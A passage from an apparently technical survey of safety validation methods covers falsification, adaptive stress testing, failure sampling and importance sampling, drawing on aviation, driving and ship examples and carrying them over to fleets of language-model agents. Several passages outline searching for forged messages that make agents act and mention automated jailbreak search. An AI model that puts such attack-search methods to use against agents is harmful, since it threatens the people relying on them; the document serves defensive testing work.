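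Risk here is the probability of each set of outages multiplied by the size of the blackout it causes, added up over sets of two and three lines. In the Polish model, the mildest correlation tested (at most 0.05, fading over about 100 km) raised the risk to 1.5 times its value under independence. The strongest (at most 0.15, fading over about 300 km) raised it to 5.8 times. For the US grid, the mildest correlation raised the risk to about 1.3 times its value under independence, and the strongest raised it to between 4.3 and 4.6 times.

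Correlation also increased triple outages' share of the risk. In the Polish model, it rose from less than 1% under independence to about 9% at the strongest correlation, and in the US model it rose from 3–5% to 16–24%. An engineer who assumed independence could reasonably have ignored triple outages. Clarfeld and colleagues chose the correlations instead of measuring them and gave every line the same outage rate, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

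Agents have no physical layout that links their failures, so those that fail together are more likely to share a model, prompt, tool or source of information. Nagaraj and Lee use the same hidden-variable method to model a fleet of customer-service agents, with one common factor for the whole fleet. They simulate 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each. An attack affects 3% of episodes and the correlation between the hidden variables is 0.55, so if one agent is under attack, the chance that another is too is about 23%.

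During an attack, agents make more harmful moves, and the harm is harder to undo and reaches further. Multiplying the averages of these factors ignores that they rise together. It gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the simulated average was $1,775.

Nagaraj and Lee then asked how much money per agent a company would need to cover a one-in-a-hundred outcome, counting only recoverable losses. For a single agent it was $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, losses largely averaged out and the figure fell to $153. With 256 agents on one shared model, it was $782, about five times as much. The simulation shows that a shared model can cancel much of the benefit of having many agents, but its settings, including the correlation, are illustrative, so the dollar figures don't predict what a company would lose.

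### Checking how much depends on the disturbance model

Since much of a disturbance model for agents will be guesswork, the engineer should repeat the analysis with different guesses:

1. Mark each number in the model as measured, borrowed from a similar system, or guessed.
2. Change the guessed numbers one at a time, across the widest range that an informed colleague would defend. Reweighting old runs can save simulations here, but it cannot add a disturbance that none of those runs contained.
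3. Change the dependence between agents while holding each agent's own error rate fixed, as Clarfeld and colleagues did. Vary its form as well as its strength.
4. Change several numbers moderately at the same time. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a moderate push on everything at once took every type of harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit.
5. Measure the result for the whole population. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, no limit on single episodes broke, because correlation affects the losses of the fleet as a whole.
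6. Report which conclusions hold in every version, and give a range for the rest.

The form of the dependence belongs on this list because it can change the failure rate. In the relay example, the last two rows below have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between pairs of relays, but their failure rates differ by a factor of almost four.

| Disturbance model | Each relay accepts in | Correlation between two relays | Failures per million runs |
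|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% of runs | 0 | 1 |
| Independent errors, twice as frequent | 2% of runs | 0 | 8 |
| Hidden common factor | 1% of runs | 0.1 | About 260 |
| Shared fault | 1% of runs | 0.1 | About 1,000 |

In all four versions the three relays are the weak point, so the engineer can safely decide to protect them, but how to do so depends on what causes the errors. Halving each relay's own error rate would prevent seven out of eight failures if errors are independent, but almost none if the cause is a shared fault. Moving the relays to different models might remove the shared fault, but would not reduce independent errors.

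## Falsification tools and adversarial scenario generation

A falsifier avoids most of this guesswork because it needs only the range of values each disturbance can take, not how likely those values are. An optimiser varies the disturbances to reduce robustness, and the search can stop once it finds a run with robustness below zero.

### One search, step by step

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard example in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Robustness is therefore 120 minus the top speed in that period. The input is ten numbers: the throttle setting at seven moments spread over 50 seconds, and the brake setting at three. The simulator fills in the values between them.

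Simulated annealing is one of the oldest ways to search for such an input. It works like this:

1. Pick ten numbers at random, run the simulator and compute robustness.
2. Change the numbers slightly, staying within the allowed ranges, and run it again.
3. If robustness is below zero, return the input and stop.
4. If robustness has fallen, continue from the new input. If it has risen, continue from the new input anyway with probability exp(−β × increase), and otherwise go back to the old one.
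5. Repeat from step 2, gradually raising β, until the budget runs out.

Step 4 lets the search escape a local minimum, an input that is better than its neighbours but still safe. Suppose a change lowers the top speed from 110 to 105, which raises robustness from 10 to 15. The search accepts this change 61% of the time with β at 0.1 and less than 1% of the time with β at 1.

The car is a hard case because it reaches only 120.2 even at full throttle throughout. If the throttle is full at the first three moments and zero afterwards, it starts to close before the 20 seconds are up, and the car reaches 119.6. The failing inputs therefore lie in a small corner of the input space.

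A single unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. For one set of tests, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately chose requirements that simulated annealing broke in 55% to 90% of 1,000 attempts. One attempt would therefore miss a known failure 10% to 45% of the time. Ten independent attempts would all miss the hardest of these failures only about three times in 10,000, so restarting the search from different inputs is worthwhile.

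### What each search needs from the simulator

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs from a probability distribution, keeps the best-scoring 1% to 20%, refits the distribution to those and draws again. In the relay example, where the score is the share of agents that act, the best runs in an early batch are those with the most wrong acceptances. Refitting then raises every agent's acceptance rate, not just the relays'.

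A rapidly exploring random tree searches the simulation's states. It picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already visited, tries disturbances that lead towards the target, and adds the resulting state to the tree. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences instead. It extends a promising sequence by one step, simulates the rest of the run, and uses the outcome to update its estimate for every earlier step.

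| Search | What the simulator must provide | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | One score per finished run | Flat stretches of the score; long runs, because the space of inputs grows exponentially with length |
| Cross-entropy method | One score per finished run, for large batches | Batches too small to fit the distribution well; local minima |
| Rapidly exploring random tree | The full state, and a way to restart from it or replay a run exactly | Many target states that the system cannot reach; randomness outside the search's control |
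| Monte Carlo tree search | A way to advance one step at a time and replay earlier steps | Too many possible disturbances at each step |

Corso and colleagues discuss most of these limits, and Moss (2021) adds the limits of the cross-entropy method in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*.

The state-based search is the hardest to transfer to language-model agents. The distance between two traffic situations can be calculated from positions and speeds, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sets of 200 message histories. Exact replay is also difficult because a model may word its reply differently each time. The simulator therefore has to store the replies or control the random choices behind them. Tree search does not need the state, but 200 agents that each accept or reject in the same round give 2²⁰⁰ possible next steps. The two methods that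 need only a final score are easier to set up, but they ignore everything that happened during the run.

### The working tools

Two MATLAB toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, became the standard falsifiers for control systems. Both compute robustness from a temporal logic formula and offer a choice of optimisers. S-TaLiRo includes simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method. Breach adds CMA-ES, which repeatedly adapts a bell-shaped distribution to the best inputs so far. Many newer tools build on one of the two.

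Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and engineers can plug in a different optimiser or simulator. This makes it a more natural starting point than S-TaLiRo for agent simulations, which are usually written in Python. VerifAI, a toolkit developed mainly for systems with machine-learned components, works with Scenic, a language for describing a family of scenes in a short program. For example, an engineer might specify a car parked at a slight angle to the kerb, and VerifAI then searches the scenes that match.

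### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini et al., 2026) describes its latest falsification round. The benchmarks include the car transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, a pacemaker, a steam condenser and an F-16's ground-avoidance system. The standard setup was ten attempts per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. Teams ran their own tools, and the organisers checked submitted inputs where their software supported the benchmark.

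Eight tools took part, including two new ones, GLLMPro and CRLFal. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs based on the requirement and the scores so far. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step based on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. The table compares these two with random sampling and with ForeSee, which uses tree search to decide which part of the formula to target. All these results use the fixed input format, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of simulations per successful attempt.

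| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| After shifting into first gear, car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10 (21) | 10 of 10 (34) | 10 of 10 (41) | 10 of 10 (36) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 of 10 (472) | 10 of 10 (252) | 10 of 10 (53) | 9 of 10 (317) |
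| Last two cars in the line regularly keep a gap of at least 8 for 5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (523) | 8 of 10 (44) | No result |
| Pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 of 10 (576) | 0 of 10 | No result | 10 of 10 (5) |

Khandait and colleagues name no winner because the tools differ in their setup and not every team attempted every requirement. Ranked by success rate and then by average number of simulations, GLLMPro comes first on nine of the 24 requirements with the fixed input format, leaving out the synthetic models, and CRLFal comes first on seven. FReaK did not take part. In a comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it was the best tool on 20 of 21 requirements from 2025.

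Random sampling broke 15 of the 24 requirements in all ten attempts. Many of these failures are therefore not rare in the input space, and success on them is weak evidence that a tool can find a one-in-a-million event. On the first-gear requirement, random sampling needed fewer simulations than five of the seven tools that reported results.

The steam condenser is a better test of what falsifiers miss. No tool found a failure in the 2026 round, although FReaK had found one in all ten attempts the year before, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did so in the format that lets teams choose how to describe an input signal. A search can find only the signals that its description allows, so some tools may have excluded the signals that cause failures.

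Part-X, another optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, also estimates what share of the input space fails. On the F-16, it found no failures, and its 95% upper limit for that share was zero. Yet Ψ-TaLiRo's main optimiser found violations of the same requirement in all ten attempts, using 123 simulations on average. The only inputs are the aircraft's starting angles, within fixed ranges, so a different description of the input cannot explain the different results. Part-X bases its limit on a statistical model fitted to the runs it has sampled, and such a model can miss a small failing region.

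### Why a language model can guess the answer

GLLMPro found a violation of the speed requirement in its first simulation in every attempt. ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, found none in ten attempts, even though its developers had given it a hint to favour high throttle and low braking.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested where this advantage comes from, using their tool LLM-Falsifier. When they hid the requirement and the names of the inputs, a small model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed once in ten attempts. With both in the prompt, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average, because it did not have to discover by trial and error that the throttle makes the car go faster.

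With a stronger model and at most 100 simulations per attempt, LLM-Falsifier matched or beat the best 2025 tool on 14 of 21 requirements. It did badly where names gave little help or the robustness score was flat. It never found a violation of two of the four gear requirements, because gears change in whole steps and the score stays the same for long stretches. On the neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random sampling succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average.

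Messages and roles in agent populations are in ordinary language, which a model can reason about, so an agent called "dispatch coordinator" is an obvious target. But if the three relays are labelled agent 17, agent 84 and agent 122, the labels give the model no basis for trying them first, and the share of agents acting on the notice is a nearly flat score.

### Other road users as adversaries

In automated driving, the disturbances are mostly other road users. The most direct approach varies another car's path to minimise the distance between that car and the vehicle under test. Corso and colleagues cite 2019 work that penalises paths that break traffic rules, so that the other car doesn't simply swerve into the vehicle.

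A learned adversary replaces the fixed path with a policy, a function that chooses the other car's next move from the current situation. Engineers train the policy with reinforcement learning to cause failures, and they can reuse it in other starting situations. It can respond when the vehicle under test brakes or changes lane. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) calls adversarial methods the dominant approach, ahead of those that extract risky situations from recorded traffic or construct them from expert knowledge.

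Much of the later work aims to make the adversary behave realistically. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) traces this history through STRIVE, which guided its search with a model of ordinary traffic; KING, which added limits on how vehicles can physically move; and CAT, which trained the driving system against the adversary. Realism still conflicts with finding failures, because a search that only rewards collisions produces strange driving, and strict realism leaves the search fewer ways to cause a failure.

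Recent generators learn to model ordinary traffic and then make it more dangerous. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, train a network on simulated and real driving to transform ordinary scenes into dangerous ones. They report more consistent and realistic results than earlier approaches. Diffusion models are also popular, but they are slow because they turn random noise into a scene over many small steps. *RiskFlow* (2026) is faster because it generates a scenario in one step.

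AdvScene, the system in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), changes where the other vehicles start instead of how they behave. A diffusion model first learns to place vehicles realistically. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the placements to make them harder for a particular driving model to handle, and it can treat that model as a black box. Varying the starting conditions would also suit agent populations, where those conditions include tasks, permissions and shared services. In the Hugging Face attack, impossible tasks and a shared package service mattered more than any hostile message.

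Engineers who build similar generators for agents would have far less recorded traffic to train them on. Even with good records, a realistic scenario may still be unlikely. Neither the share of generated scenarios that end in a crash nor the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack measures how often those failures happen in practice.

### A valid failure that will never happen

The main weakness of falsification is that it can return a failure that will almost certainly never occur, as the coin-toss search showed in the relay example. In the extreme case, all 200 agents accept the false notice, and the natural logarithm of the run's probability is 200 × ln 0.01, or about −921. When only the relays accept it, the logarithm is 3 × ln 0.01 + 197 × ln 0.99, or about −15.8. The first run is about 10³⁹³ times less likely, but nothing in falsification favors the second.

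Even if the search starts with every agent rejecting the notice and switches randomly chosen agents to accepting one at a time, an average of about 151 agents will have accepted by the time all three relays have. Adding likelihood to the score would steer the search away from such runs, but the engineer would need a disturbance model.

An implausible failure can still expose a design fault. The run with 200 acceptances shows that nothing in the network requires agents to confirm a delivery notice with its source before acting on it. Adding that check could prevent both the likely failure and the implausible one, even if the engineer never learns which agents are the relays. The 1% error rate also does not limit an attacker who can send a convincing forgery to every agent at once.

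Falsification can also start before anyone has a credible disturbance model, though the engineer must then judge each failure by working out what would have to go wrong for it to happen. This is feasible for a handful of failures, but a search that returns thousands doesn't show which to fix first.

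## Adaptive stress testing for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by including their likelihood in the search. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, who set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that maximise

p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

among all runs that end in the failure event. Here s₁ is the simulator's state at the first step, and p(x₁ | s₁) is the probability of the first disturbance under the disturbance model. The product is the probability of the whole trajectory, so the answer is the most likely failure.

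### A reward for likely failures

Simulated annealing picks a whole input at once and uses only its final score. Lee and colleagues choose one disturbance at a time, so the search can go back to a promising moment and continue differently. They model the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. The actions are the disturbances, and reinforcement learning searches for the sequence with the highest total reward.

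Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which leads to a reward with three parts:

- Each step before the end earns ln p(x | s). For true probabilities, this is zero if the disturbance is certain and more negative the less likely it is.
- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, usually zero.
- A run that ends safely pays a penalty, usually its miss distance.

Reinforcement learning often gives less weight to later rewards. Adaptive stress testing has to weight every step equally, or the search would favour runs whose unlikely disturbances come late.

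The size of the penalty matters. The table shows total scores in the relay example when the other 197 agents all reject the false notice and the bonus is zero.

| Relays that accept | ln of the run's probability | Score with a penalty of 10 | Score with a penalty of 20 | Score with a penalty of 20 per relay that rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −12.0 | −22.0 | −62.0 |
| 1 | −6.6 | −16.6 | −26.6 | −46.6 |
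| 2 | −11.2 | −21.2 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| 3 (failure) | −15.8 | −15.8 | −15.8 | −15.8 |

With a penalty of 10, the run in which no relay accepts the notice still scores best, because it is so much more likely than the failure. The two log-probabilities differ by 13.8, so the penalty has to be larger than that. A penalty of 20 ranks the failure first, but the first and second acceptances each worsen the score, so a search that builds on its best runs would abandon runs with one or two acceptances. Applying a penalty of 20 for each relay that still rejects the notice makes every acceptance improve the score.

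*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) combines a large flat penalty with an optional term that grows with the distance from failure. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the penalty is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the two.

The choice of units can also make the penalty too small compared with the likelihood terms. With the miss distance in feet, the penalty for a pass at 600 feet would be 600 points, while the likelihood terms of one near collision in Lee and colleagues' tests add up to about −40, so causing a failure clearly takes priority. If an engineer used the robustness of the relay rule instead, the penalty would be at most 0.5, and the search would return runs in which nothing happens.

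This reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so a cascade that reaches 51% of the agents earns the same bonus as one that reaches all of them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, changes the reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

### Searching over random seeds

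The Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee and colleagues the ACAS X prototype they were testing as a compiled binary that keeps its own memory from one step to the next. Another program can start the binary and move it forward, but cannot read, save or restore that memory. This is a problem for tree search, which has to return to earlier states and try different actions.

Their solution uses the simulator's random number generator, which always produces the same values from the same starting number, called a seed. At each step the search chooses a seed instead of a disturbance, and the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. To return to an earlier moment, the search resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. This also restores the binary's hidden memory, because the binary receives the same inputs as before.

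One pass of this Monte Carlo tree search works as follows:

1. *Progressive widening.* Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree. If the number of seeds tried at this point is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits so far, draw a new seed and use it.
2. *Selection.* Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that has followed the seed, and n is the number of times the search has used it. The second term favours seeds with few trials. Repeat both steps at each later point in the tree.
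3. *Rollout.* On reaching a moment that is not yet in the tree, add it, then finish the run with random seeds.
4. *Update.* Add up the rewards and adjust Q for each seed along the path. Save the run if it is the best so far, because the tree does not record rollouts.

There are so many possible seeds that, without progressive widening, the search would almost never use the same one twice. It could not build on its earlier runs and would amount to direct sampling. The ACAS X tests used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. With these values, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds and one with 2,000 visits has about 320, so the search uses each of the 320 about six times on average.

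The simulator only has to reset, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. Each step returns the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance, and whether the failure event has occurred. This requires no access to the internals of the system under test, so the method works on a compiled binary without source code.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot adjust a disturbance slightly and has to draw a new one instead. This makes it good at finding rare combinations of fairly ordinary steps, but poor at finding a single very rare step.

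In the relay example, suppose the penalty counts the relays that reject. It takes about 100 seeds on average to find one that makes the first relay accept in round 1. The search can build on that run, so the second and third relays take about 100 seeds each in the next two rounds. With the ACAS X settings, the search has to visit a point about 500 times before it has tried 100 seeds there. The three rounds therefore take about 1,500 runs, or 6 million model calls, if the search wastes no runs. Direct sampling takes a million runs on average to produce one failure.

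But if all three relays decided in the same round, a single seed would determine all three decisions, and only one seed in a million would produce the failure. The tree would then offer no advantage over direct sampling.

### Near collisions in the ACAS X prototype

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the encounter model and searched each one with 2,000 passes, letting each run last up to 50 seconds. The search could vary only the pilots' own manoeuvres. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed alerts, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

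Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then steered each encounter towards one, so this 18% is not a failure rate.

A separate test gave tree search and direct sampling equal computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time limit rose, and direct sampling found none at any limit. Equal time is a fairer basis for comparison than an equal number of runs, because tree search also spends time maintaining its tree.

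The failures rarely had a single cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before a pilot responded. In one such encounter, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first pilot, but by the time the pilot responded, the first aircraft was below the second and climbed towards it. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the next response delay left too little time to prevent a near collision 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available.

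Other failures combined a tight turn with a fast descent, or involved a pilot who manoeuvred against the alert before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most encounters where the pilot did this, and only very aggressive manoeuvres led to a near collision. Lee and colleagues judged many of the combinations in both kinds of failure to be very rare in real flight, but the developers could still learn from them how a pilot's delay can turn correct advice into harmful advice. A test with three aircraft also exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate.

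### Comparing a new system with an old one

Developers who replace a system often want to know where the new version is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for these cases by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline. The reward rises if the tested system fails or comes close, and falls if the baseline does. It also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs. Developers could instead search for failures in the new system alone and replay each one on the old, but that search would not take the old system's behavior into account.

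The two simulators draw the same disturbances as long as both systems behave alike. When only one system issues an alert, the aircraft fly differently in the two simulators, and the same seed can then produce different disturbances.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, in 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Among these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. With the roles reversed, 39 runs ended in a near collision under TCAS only.

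The 28 runs came from 10 starting points and the 39 from 22. Runs from the same starting point tend to be similar, so the number of starting points is the better comparison. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. This is modest evidence on its own, but it agrees with much larger simulations. On three sets of simulated encounters, the largest with 75 million, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

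The large simulations measure how much safer ACAS X is on average, while the differential search finds encounters where it does worse than TCAS. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one encounter where ACAS X failed, two aircraft were each moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second, so they closed at least 700 feet in the five seconds before the pilots responded. With TCAS, the same encounter produced no alert and the aircraft passed safely.

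TCAS showed weaknesses when it reversed its advice. In one encounter, it alerted both pilots just as their aircraft crossed in altitude, and their responses brought the aircraft back together. It then reversed the alerts, and the aircraft crossed twice more, nearly colliding on the third crossing.

The same approach could help a company that wants to replace the model behind its agents. The company would search for conditions in which the new agents fail and the old ones do not. But the two language models would word their replies differently starting with the first message, so the two simulations would diverge much sooner than the aircraft simulations.

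### Learned adversaries and cheaper simulators

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a policy learned by a neural network. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled how one or two pedestrians moved and how noisy the car's sensors were.

The learned search found more likely collisions in all three scenarios. One reason is that tree search has to draw sensor noise at random, while the network can learn to set it close to zero when it isn't needed. A single seed also sets both pedestrians' movements, so tree search could not easily change one without changing the other.

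The gain in speed is harder to judge because the published step counts for tree search are the average for one run multiplied by 100. By those counts, tree search used about 600 and 1,600 times as many simulator steps as the learned search in two scenarios, and about twice as many in the third. Per run, the first two ratios fall to about 6 and 16. In the third scenario, tree search needed about 18,500 steps to reach its first collision, while the learned search used 800,000.

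That third scenario was also the only one useful to the car's designers, because the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. The pedestrian was at fault in the other two, so Koren and colleagues recommend counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

A learned search still needs thousands of runs, which is a problem if each one is slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search a cheap simulator and then transfer the failure to a detailed one with the backward algorithm:

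1. Find a failing run in the cheap simulator.
2. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that run, and train the network until it causes a failure from there.
3. Move the starting point four steps back and train again.
4. Continue to the beginning of the run. If five moves in a row produce no failure, discard the run as an artefact of the cheap simulator.

Each stage is easy because the network has already learned how to finish the run. The method needed between 4.7% and 44% as many steps in the detailed simulator as a direct search. The reduction was largest when only the detailed simulator included the car's laser-based perception system. In that case, the method took 6,330 detailed steps instead of 135,000, but it also took 100,000 steps in the less detailed simulator.

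With DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the search found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. The earlier search, which needed less compute per step, had used about 265,000 steps. That many steps would have taken almost four weeks in DriveSim.

An engineer could do the same with agents by searching a network of small models first and then moving to the deployed models. However, the deployed models may have failures that the small ones don't. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it because they want one likely, instructive failure.

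### Ships and other recent applications

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing beyond aircraft and cars. *ASTPrompter* (2024) uses it to find likely text that leads a language model to produce unsafe content. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses a related tree search to plan reliability tests.

The most detailed recent example is *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator assembled from sealed components, which different companies might supply. The search steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It could change a ship's course by at most 30 degrees at a time, and every waypoint had to bring the ship closer to its destination.

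Over five training runs, the learned search caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of the 100 traffic situations used for training. It used a network with memory because sealed components reveal only part of the simulator's state. But a version without memory reached 65.2%, and its results varied from 58% to 71% between runs, so the benefit of memory is uncertain. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

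Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The collision rate of the trained search fell from 68% to 19%, mostly because the search had been trained on the old system. After retraining on both versions, the search caused collisions in 55% of situations. Whenever a company updates the model behind its agents, the same effect could make the new version look safer than it is, so a fair comparison requires retraining the search on each version.

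This reward favours smooth courses and courses that intercept the tested ship, but it does not use a disturbance model based on real traffic. The results therefore show that fairly natural-looking manoeuvres can make the system fail, but not which of them are most likely at sea.

### How much of the risk one failure holds

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose a system has one failing path with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of one in a billion each. Adaptive stress testing, if it works perfectly, returns the first path. The others have a combined probability of one in 100,000, ten times that of the first, so repairing the first path would remove only about 9% of the risk.

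Koren and colleagues note in their account of the reward that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. This limit only loosely constrains the total probability of failure unless there are few failing paths, and the relay network has 2¹⁹⁷ of them, one for every combination of decisions by the other agents. The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and reinforcement learning can settle on a local maximum instead.

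The problem grows with the number of agents, even when the cause and the overall failure rate do not change. With 200 agents, the most likely failing run accounts for about a seventh of the failure probability. With 2,000 agents and the same three relays, it would account for about two billionths, because in almost every run some ordinary agents accept the notice.

The engineer can correct for this by leaving out the decisions that don't affect the outcome and calculating the probability that the three relays accept, whatever the others do. The engineer can find out which acceptances matter in a failing run by reversing them one at a time and rerunning the simulation.

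### Near-copies of one failure

Asking for more than one failure does not solve the problem, because the next most likely failures are usually variations on the most likely one. In the relay example, they are the 197 runs in which one ordinary agent accepts along with the three relays. Each is 1/99 as likely as the first failure, and all have the same cause.

Suppose the network also had a second weakness, which required four other agents to accept. The most likely run that exposed it would have the same probability as each of those 197 copies, so a list of the ten most likely failures would probably not include it.

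A simple remedy is to protect the relays so that the first failure can no longer occur, then search again. Another is to start from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did with their encounters. When nobody knows where failures lie, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs. Experts can also guide the search by naming critical states, as in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023).

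### Sampling the whole range of failures

A more thorough remedy is to sample failures in proportion to their probability instead of searching for a single best run. The samples then show mostly common kinds of failure, with occasional rare ones. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats this as Bayesian inference about which disturbances probably occurred, given that a run failed.

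*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) derives an exact rule for systems whose next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. The rule multiplies the normal probability of each disturbance by v(next state) / v(current state), where v(s) is the probability of eventual failure from state s.

In the relay network, v is one in a million at the start and one in 10,000 after the first relay accepts. The rule therefore multiplies that relay's probability of accepting by 100, from 0.01 to 1, and does the same for the other two relays. An ordinary agent's decision does not change v, so its probability stays at 0.01. Every run now fails, with about two ordinary acceptances on average, as in real failures. But the rule requires v for every state, and an engineer who knew those values would already know the failure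 rate.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) learns an approximation instead. The method draws runs from the disturbance model and computes the robustness of each, then trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that produce a requested level of robustness. Each round requests runs closer to failure, uses the 30% or 50% closest to failure to set the next robustness target, and retrains the model, until the target reaches the failure threshold.

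They compared this method with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, giving each the same number of simulations. For reference, they collected 1,000 true failures of each system by direct sampling, which took two billion runs for a simulated lunar lander. Coverage in the table is the share of those true failures with at least one generated run close by.

| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of true failures |
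|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | None |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |

Adaptive stress testing caused the lander to fail more often than the diffusion model did, but almost always in the same way. The lander can miss its pad on either side, which partly explains why adaptive stress testing had low coverage. The F-16 failures did not form separate groups, yet coverage was even lower, so a search for the single most likely run can miss most of the variety within one kind of failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because adaptive stress testing does not aim for coverage, but it shows how little we can learn about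 failures in general from the method's output.

Other methods also weigh how severe a failure is. *RADIUM* (2024) samples disturbances by both their likelihood and the harm they cause, and found more varied failures than a search for the worst case. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) uses similar sampling to find failures and suggest repairs. Both speed up the search with gradients, which show how a small change in each disturbance would alter the outcome. A sealed binary does not provide gradients, nor does a language model that the engineer can reach only through a provider's interface.

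The diffusion method works without gradients, but Delecki and colleagues tested it on numerical disturbances such as sensor noise. To test agents that exchange messages, the generator would have to write plausible text. Even a perfect sample of failures would show only how common each kind is among failures, not how often the system fails.

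## Importance sampling for failure probabilities

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails by drawing disturbances from a proposal distribution q instead of the disturbance model p, then weighting the samples to correct for the difference.

The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over every disturbance sequence x that leads to failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

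P(failure) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)], summed over failing x.

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, in which a failing run contributes its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and a safe run contributes zero. The estimate from N runs is therefore the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by N. It is correct on average as long as q gives every failing sequence some chance of occurring.

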